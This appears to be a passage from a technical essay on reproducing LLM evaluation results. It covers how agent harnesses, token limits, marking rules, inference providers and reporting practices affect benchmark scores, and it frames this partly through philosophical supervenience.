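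On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B completed none in Codex and 26% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 42% and 47%. In a separate experiment with a purpose-built harness, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS's score on these tasks from 0.18 to almost zero but left Qwen's at 0.44.

Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent produced an answer at all. On calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that produced one differed by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. On questions answered under every harness, scores usually differed by only two to six points.

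### Large harness effects

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. For example, they cite SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all used SEAL. These figures come from a public leaderboard, and the two harnesses differ in many ways, so we can't tell from them which feature produced the gain.

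In a controlled test, the researchers ran three models in three versions of a harness on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal version did not retry failed tools or check the model's work. The improved version shortened the history and retried failures. The full version also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over two runs.

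| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model leads in each column, though GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 are only half a point apart in the second. The researchers found that the variance of a model's scores across harnesses averages 18.48, while the variance of a harness's scores across models averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction adds equally to both averages, so the ratio exceeds one only if the harness effect is larger than the model effect. Dividing up the variation in the nine scores as in the invented example attributes 88% of it to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model.

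The two runs of each pair never differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly little. If even 7% of the problems changed outcome between runs, differences of two or three points would be common. Even that much noise would not easily explain the gains of 8.5 to 13 points between the minimal and full versions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses designed for one benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small selection of SWE-bench Verified problems, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Zhang and colleagues quote gaps on this leaderboard of 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 (68% against 34%) and GPT-5, and nearly 48 points for o4-mini. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's did better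 in SeeAct.

Even with a specialised harness, a score can understate what a model can do. The leaderboard's team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with their specialised harness. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in a harness based on Claude Code, and the model did so much better that the team declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists 77.8% for this pairing. Part of the improvement came from correcting errors in the grading.

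Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Six of the seven harnesses produced the best score for at least one model. They ran each combination only once, so some of these leads may be luck.

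In the published averages, the model accounts for 51% of the variation, the harness for 11%, and interaction and noise together for 38%. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the figures are 71%, 11% and 17%. Much of the apparent interaction therefore came from that one model, which was badly suited to two of the harnesses.

### Small harness effects

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three trials of each combination. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from different companies, and in its own company's harness. After allowing for each benchmark's difficulty, they estimated an effect for every model and harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects had a range of 0.451, 5.2 times the harness effects' range of 0.087.

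No Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code, so the experiment could not detect a bad match between a model and a rival company's harness. The 5.2 is a ratio of ranges, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 7.8 is a ratio of variances. The square root of 7.8, about 2.8, is on a scale comparable to the 5.2.

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness alters results more than running the same agent again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On 45 hard problems, 13% of outcomes changed between typical repeat runs of one agent, 13% changed with a different harness, and 26% changed with a different model. The harness also had little effect on which files an agent edited.

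With only 45 problems, even a true gap of 13 points would be detected only about half the time, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on another 447 problems. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% confidence interval for the difference was within five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

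The other four comparisons all involved OpenCode and one of two Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other harnesses, probably because of a limit on response length. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its trials ended that way. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, a suggestive but not statistically significant increase. On the hard problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

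Harnesses with similar success rates can still differ in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found that neither of these specialised products beat METR's own simpler harnesses on time horizon when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes about half the time.

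### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in what they compared.

| Experiment | Models | Harnesses | Runs | Harness differences | Model differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 of similar ability | 3 versions, minimal to full | 2 | 8.5–13 points | 2.5–5 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 released harnesses | 1 | 5–9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for one | 11–15 points in the five best harnesses |
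| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight | 5 released harnesses | 3 | 12% of variation, plus 12% interaction | 58% of variation |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, weak to strong | 4, two per model | 3 | Range of 0.087 | Range of 0.451 |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 4 | 3 released harnesses | 1–2 | Within 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons | About 22–27 points |

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues chose three whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of each other, which suits a company choosing between leading models but leaves little model variation to find. Shi and colleagues included models as far apart as GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6, which suits someone asking whether a good harness can make up for a weak model. On the patient-history tasks, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five of Wang and colleagues' models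 but 1.45 with the three they treated as their main ones, so leaving out two models changed the larger source of variance from the model to the harness.

The harnesses differed in quality too. A minimal harness can perform well, as mini-SWE-agent's results show, but one that handles errors badly leaves a lot of room for improvement. Sometimes the fault is in the *adapter*, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Wang and colleagues had to change some defaults before their comparison. For instance, ZeroClaw stopped offering the model tools after about eleven rounds, so they raised the limit to 200. Shi and colleagues checked their adapters against the original benchmarks, which makes it less likely that they mistook an adapter fault for a harness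 effect.

How much a harness helps depends on the task. Features for managing long histories, for example, don't help when the history is short. In Wang and colleagues' purpose-built harness, turning off the summaries of older steps lowered Qwen's score on browser tasks by 0.39 but had almost no effect on calculations. Differences between harnesses are also hard to see on a very easy test. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93–95% of the problems in Liu and Han's larger set, so no harness could have improved its score by much.

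Noise can make a small effect look large. Liu and Han cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran one unchanged agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that its scores could vary by up to six points. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Someone who had only the second run would have reported a harness effect. Noise can't explain a gap of 34 points, but it could account for many of the smaller differences that people attribute to harnesses.

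### What these effects mean for supervenience

Strict supervenience on the weights allows no exceptions, so even a tiny harness effect is a counterexample. An agent's expected score is the average it would get over a very large number of runs. If two agents with the same weights have expected scores of 70.0 and 70.1, expected score does not supervene on the weights. Qwen3.8-27B scores eight to nine points lower in OpenCode, which is good evidence that its expected score depends on the harness. Two single runs with different scores would not be enough evidence, since the agents' expected scores might still be equal.

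Like the system-prompt experiments, these results are consistent with the wide version of the local thesis, because different harnesses send the model different tokens. But they show that knowing which weights an agent runs is not enough to determine its score.

The model can still matter when the harness has a large effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 each, so the benefit of the better harness may have depended on the weights. The 88% describes variation among nine chosen pairs, and does not mean that the harness produced 88% of any one pair's score. A score depends on both model and harness, as a rectangle's area depends on both width and height. If a set of rectangles have nearly the same width, differences in height explain most of the variation in their areas,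 but that does not make height responsible for most of any one rectangle's area.

A test can be built so that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, which asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left retrying, removing duplicates and submitting to the models, and checked the records against the right answers, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

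## What reproducing an evaluation result requires

How much of the original evaluation someone must copy to check a published score depends on what they want to reproduce. Nobody can copy the whole world, but copying only the weights is not enough if changing the harness can move the score by ten points.

### Four aims of reproduction

Suppose a laboratory reports that one model solved 60% of a set of medical tasks and a rival solved 52%, and a hospital is considering using the higher-scoring model. A second team trying to reproduce the result might want that model to produce the same text, token for token. It might want only the same score, within chance variation, or only the same conclusion that the first model beats the second. Or it might want to know whether the model will behave in the hospital as it did in the laboratory.

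A team can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. When an engine reused stored results, more than a third of Verma's texts changed, but average accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. A ranking can stay the same even if both models' scores drop. A model can repeat its benchmark score exactly but behave differently in a hospital, where it receives different questions through different software.

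The table shows what the team must hold fixed for each aim if the local thesis (in its wide reading) is true, if a bounded configuration fixes behaviour, and if the global thesis is true.

| Aim | Local view | Bounded-configuration view | Global view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tokens | Weights, full input, decoding settings and seed | The same, plus engine, number format, hardware, and either the batch or batch-invariant kernels | The whole deployment context, including other users' requests |
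| Same score, within error | Weights, decoding settings and the same kind of inputs | A closely similar harness, engine, tools and limits | Also similar users, connected systems and oversight |
| Same ranking | Both models' weights, tested on the same kind of inputs | One configuration for both models, or a declared range | The same surroundings for both models |
| Same behaviour in another deployment | Inputs like those in the original test | Every component that affects the behaviour | No guarantee, because the deployment context has changed |

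On every view, the team also needs the same marking method, because a score depends on the marking rule as well as the outputs. The local column lists what the thesis implies, but this is not always enough in practice, because batch size can change the text on an ordinary server. Under the last entry in the global column, results may still carry over, but a team needs some other reason to expect the same behaviour.

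### How a token limit moved a score from 0.08% to 93.18%

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K under seven limits on response length, keeping the weights, prompts, greedy decoding and marking rule the same.

| Limit in tokens | Correct answers | Responses that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
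| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model got one problem right. It normally writes out its working before the answer, so a low limit usually stops it before it gives an answer.

A defender of the local thesis can count the limit as a decoding setting, since it determines only when the engine stops. But a paper that reported only the weights, the prompts and "greedy decoding" would omit the setting that produced almost the whole score.

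Nobody would take 0.08% for the model's real ability. The 51.55% from the run with a 256-token limit is more likely to mislead, because it looks like an ordinary score for a weaker model. Models that reason at length need an even higher limit. In a separate run with reasoning switched on and the same 256-token limit, the reasoning used up all the tokens and accuracy was 8.4%.

The marking rule can matter almost as much, because identical tokens can get different scores under different rules. Verma marked one fixed set of responses with three rules for finding the answer. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule that looked for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

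The two experiments also produced different strict scores, 92.04% and 87.87%, with the same model, benchmark, engine version and 512-token limit. Some other part of the procedure, such as the prompt or the exact form of the strict rule, must have differed.

Verma recommends that evaluators report the limit on response length, the lengths of the responses, the share that reached the limit, and the conditions that make the engine stop. They should use a separate set of problems to choose the limit, raising it until almost every response finishes and the score levels off.

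### When small differences stay small

A second laboratory can never match the first in every respect. It may have newer GPUs or a later version of the inference engine. Exact supervenience doesn't help here, because it applies only when the base is the same. The laboratory needs some reason to think that a small difference in configuration will change the score only slightly.

Kim described a relation of this kind, *similarity-based supervenience*, in 1987. In the strong version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, any two things that are not largely different in their B-properties are not largely different in their A-properties, even if they are in different worlds. The weak version compares only things in the same world. If we can measure the distance d between two things in each respect, we can write the strong version as

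d_B(x, y) ≤ δ → d_A(x, y) ≤ ε

Here δ is the largest difference in the base that counts as small, and ε is the largest difference in the result we will accept.

Exact supervenience does not imply that small differences in the base make only small differences in what supervenes on it. A painting's beauty may be the same in every perfect copy, yet one misplaced brush stroke could spoil it. A server with deterministic kernels might always give the same text for the same weights and input, but a tiny change to one weight could change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and with it the rest of the response.

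Similarity-based supervenience does not imply exact supervenience either, because it allows small differences in the result even when the base is identical. Suppose a model's accuracy varies by half a point with server load, and small changes to the weights or inputs never change it by more than one point. Accuracy would then fail to supervene exactly on weights and inputs, but it would satisfy the similarity-based version with ε set at one point.

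Evaluators have a practical use for similarity-based supervenience, since every approximate replication relies on some version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this kind of supervenience has any interesting philosophical uses.

Whether it holds for language models depends on the result and the change. Changes in rounding often alter the exact text of a greedy response but usually have little effect on average accuracy on a large benchmark. But Pape and colleagues found that removing a single unwanted start token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 8.34 points in Ollama. In the token-limit experiment, doubling the limit from 256 to 512 added 40 points, while doubling it from 512 to 1,024 added about one. An evaluator therefore has to test which changes matter, because counting the settings that differ doesn't show how close two configurations are.

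### Two laboratories with the same model

Unrecorded differences can affect a comparison of scores. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories test the same weights. Each draws its own 500 tasks at random from one large pool, and the model attempts each task once and succeeds about 60% of the time.

The standard error of one laboratory's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.19 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.19 = 3.10 points. About 95% of the time, then, the two scores will differ by no more than

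1.96 × 3.10 ≈ 6.1 points

This calculation assumes that the laboratories use equivalent configurations. Suppose instead that their engines, prompts and limits differ in ways that neither recorded, and that each laboratory's configuration shifts its expected score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances add, so the range becomes

1.96 × √(2 × 2.19² + 2 × 3²) ≈ 10.3 points

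If one laboratory gets 64% and the other 56%, the gap looks like a failed replication under the first calculation but like ordinary variation under the second.

Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from the same pool and that the normal distribution is a good approximation. The second also assumes that the two shifts are normally distributed with an average of zero, and that they are independent of each other and of the tasks. If many tasks came in related groups, such as ten questions about one patient, the ranges would be wider.

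More tasks would not solve the problem. With 5,000 tasks per laboratory, the first range shrinks to 1.9 points, but the second is still 8.5. Using the same 500 tasks in both laboratories removes chance differences in which tasks are drawn, but not the differences in configuration. If the two laboratories' results disagreed on 15% of those tasks, the ranges would be about 3.4 and 9.0 points.

A laboratory needs to estimate the 3-point figure by running several configurations before it sees the results, because choosing the figure afterwards would let it excuse almost any failure. The right value varies widely. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, changing only the GPUs and batch size gave standard deviations from under two points to more than nine.

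The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common analyses of benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misjudge uncertainty. Its researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with mixed models, which can estimate several sources of variation at once, including question difficulty. They found that this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches. Evaluators who test more than one configuration could add configuration as another source of variation.

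### Obstacles with closed services

An evaluator who downloads a model can control nearly everything in the table's bounded-configuration column, but one who rents access can't. Pape and colleagues surveyed 200 inference engines in January 2026. Of these, 51 were managed platforms, which run models for their customers, and all 51 were proprietary. Another 28 were routers, which pass each request to one of several providers.

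The customer's log may not contain the full input, because the service can add a hidden system prompt. The company can also change the prompt, weights or engine without notice. If it withdraws a version of a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

The serving software is usually secret too, and a fault in it can look like a weakness in the model. *DiFR* cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters or made obvious errors in code. Benchmarks run on the affected service during those weeks measured the effects of the bug as well as the model's abilities.

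Some services restrict the settings that a customer can choose. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) set the temperature to zero for nearly all models, but requests to Claude Opus 4.8 could not include sampling settings, and GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini used hidden reasoning at its default setting. The paper reports these exceptions next to the results without correcting for them, which at least lets readers see where the comparison is uneven.

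For managed platforms, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting in the request and any version information the service returns. For routers, evaluators should also record which provider and model handled each request, and whether the router retried failed requests or switched to a fallback. When evaluators can't hold these constant, they should repeat important tests and describe the results as time-dependent.

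Under these conditions, evaluators usually can't reproduce identical tokens, but they may be able to reproduce a ranking. If one closed model beats another on the same tasks in March, June and September, that ranking has some support even though nobody can rerun the March test. Evaluators can also store a large sample of responses and later use a statistical test to check whether new responses come from the same distribution. *DiFR* describes such a test, by Gao and colleagues, that needs only the responses. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but it wouldn't identify the change.

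### An audit of five providers

Outsiders can check more when the weights are public, because they can run a trusted copy. In November 2025, *DiFR* audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, sending each the same 2,000 prompts with greedy decoding and collecting about 500,000 tokens from each.

They then ran each company's text through their own copy of the model. At every position, they measured how far the score ℓ of the company's token fell below that of the copy's preferred token:

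gap = ℓ(copy's preferred token) − ℓ(company's token)

The copy always reads the company's own preceding text, so an early difference does not affect later comparisons. The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same and small when rounding has reversed a near-tie. To interpret the averages, the researchers measured four setups of their own: one in BF16, one with 8-bit weights, one with intermediate results stored in 8 bits, and one with 4-bit weights.

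Groq's average gap lay between those of the BF16 setup and the setup with 8-bit storage, which was consistent with its advertised configuration. Silicon Flow's was close to that of the setup with 8-bit weights, also as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had larger gaps. The researchers found from the responses that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. They did not try to separate this cause from others, such as lower-precision weights.

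The audit therefore gave good evidence that some companies' configurations differed from the reference, but not that their models were worse. It tested the weights, input tokens and software together, and a different template changes the input tokens. On the wide reading of the local thesis, a company could run the right weights and still get a high average gap.

A low average over half a million tokens is strong evidence that a company was running something close to the reference, at least for greedy requests on the day of the test. A dishonest company could serve the proper model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for all others. To check ordinary sampled responses with this method, an auditor needs the company's sampling procedure and a shared seed. The auditor also needs the weights, which rules out closed models unless the developer checks its own service.

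The researchers also had to decide how much difference to tolerate. When they ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's software, it differed from their vLLM reference about as much as a version with 8-bit storage did. They concluded that users must decide whether to accept such a difference as noise. That decision sets ε in the formula for similarity-based supervenience, and users can't determine it just by measuring the difference.

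### What evaluators should report

Several groups have proposed what an evaluation report should contain. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an *alignment profile* with six rows: the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction, the scaffolding and whether it varied, the deployment context, and the scope of the claim. A profile of their own experiment on Claude might describe the plain and verification prompts, give the score for verification support under each, and mark real users and oversight as "not measured". The scope would then be limited to Claude under those prompts, so the claim would not cover Claude's use in a hospital, for example.

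Authors could write "not measured" in the table to avoid awkward questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but argue that if a paper makes a claim about deployment while leaving those rows empty, the contradiction will be visible. That is an advantage over a single score, but only if reviewers read the table.

The profile is more useful for limiting claims than for repeating a test. It has no row for the engine, number format, hardware or date, so two teams with identical profiles could get different text. For models that researchers run themselves, Pape and colleagues ask for those software and hardware details, and preferably a complete copy of the software environment, but their list leaves out users and oversight.

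Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to declare the candidate boundary and the condition policy before reporting an agent's score, and to say which other results are comparable with it. The statement of comparability is the most useful of these for rankings, because readers often compare scores from different papers without checking whether the conditions match.

| Proposal | Main items to report | Most useful for reproducing |
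|---|---|---|
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Scaffolding, users, oversight, scope of the claim | Behaviour in another deployment |
| Pape and colleagues | Engine, precision, hardware, settings, templates | Tokens and scores |
| Verma | Token limit, response lengths, marking rule | Scores |
| Zhu and colleagues | Candidate, conditions, comparable results | Rankings |

Published papers often omit even basic items. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the original SWE-bench paper half marks for its inference settings. That paper named its models and stated that it used greedy decoding with one attempt per problem, but it omitted the evaluation date, the inference engine for the open-weight model, and the seed, though a seed matters little under greedy decoding.

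Evaluators can also publish the result for every question. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) comes with records of whether each model answered each question correctly under 26 configurations. The records include how often no answer could be found in the response, so readers can distinguish wrong answers from marking failures. Anyone can recompute all the paper's numbers from these records in about ten seconds without a GPU. This checks the analysis but not the original runs, since a new run might produce different answers. Readers can also use the records to test whether a ranking holds under all 26 configurations or only some.

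### Official guidance

NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". Researchers at Princeton University described the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, and called this a solid foundation for more reproducible evaluations.

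More detailed advice followed in July 2026 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same marking criteria for every model but allows more freedom with prompts. To test how a particular prompt works, evaluators should keep it the same. To find out the most a model can do, they may need a different prompt for each model, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities.

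An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports only the best has used a search procedure, and a second team that copies only the final prompt has not replicated that search. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to document each round of changes, including why they made each change and how it affected the results.

The International Network's guidance mainly covers automatically marked tests of capability. It leaves out the cases that cause the most trouble, which are tests of agents, safeguards and how models tend to behave, though the Network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. It mentions the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, as a source of ready-made benchmarks. Teams that use the same version of a benchmark in Inspect can share the code that builds prompts and marks answers, which removes some accidental differences.

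The European Union asks for more. According to the International Network, an appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. A developer could make a result reproducible by fixing every detail of an artificial test, but still fail on external validity because no customer uses the model that way. The EU's requirement covers the second and fourth aims in the table.

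### The cost of full disclosure

Recording a configuration takes little effort because software can do it automatically. In the study of pasted text, a program saved the exact model identifier, settings, output limit and timeout with every run. Testing several configurations costs more than recording one. The study's API calls cost about $108 in total, so at that price per combination, testing all 120 combinations of five engines, four system prompts, three harnesses and two number formats would cost about $13,000. Starting from one combination and changing one component at a time requires testing only 11 combinations, for about $1,200, but can miss interactions like the one between Claude and the verification prompt.

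In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, members of the Canadian government's evaluation effort favour openness by default. At a minimum, they want evaluators to disclose the test's purpose and method, the system's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. But they would withhold questions about making weapons and methods for defeating safeguards, which are dangerous to publish. They would also withhold some ordinary test questions, since a model trained on them can score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

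Withholding the questions makes exact replication impossible for most outsiders. The Canadian proposal is to give general information to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments, and detailed findings to the developer. A government institute could then repeat a dangerous test privately and publish whether it got the same score. The public would have to trust the institute, but would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

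Companies may also want to keep their serving software secret. Pape and colleagues suggest that services return a *system fingerprint*, a code that lets users track changes to the software behind a model. The code need not reveal how the software works. It would not let anyone reproduce an old result, but a researcher who saw it change between two runs could avoid treating them as repeats of the same test.

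### Whether results for one configuration are too narrow

An evaluation result can be useful even if it belongs to one configuration that few people will ever run exactly. Zhu and colleagues point out that computer benchmarks such as MLPerf and 3DMark record the tested system, software and benchmark version along with each score. People consult such scores before buying a graphics card, even though their own computers differ from the one tested.

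Buyers can do this because they have reason to think similar computers perform similarly. A result for one configuration of a language model is useful in the same way if similarity-based supervenience holds among nearby configurations, and evaluators can check whether it does. Suppose a laboratory draws ten configurations at random from a declared range of engines, prompts and harnesses. Their scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each test is large enough that the error from task sampling is negligible. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the laboratory can predict with 95% confidence that another configuration drawn at random from the same range will score between about 53% and 67%.

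That prediction is wider than the usual margin of error, but customers are more likely to need it. A published interval often reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the Canadian example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which is the range to expect with a different set of similar questions. This interval doesn't account for the customer's own prompt or harness.

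The wider prediction still applies only to configurations from the range the laboratory sampled. If all ten had a limit of 1,024 tokens, the prediction would be useless to a customer whose software stops at 256. A hospital where a pharmacist checks the advice could not use it to estimate how often dangerous advice reaches patients if none of the ten included that check.
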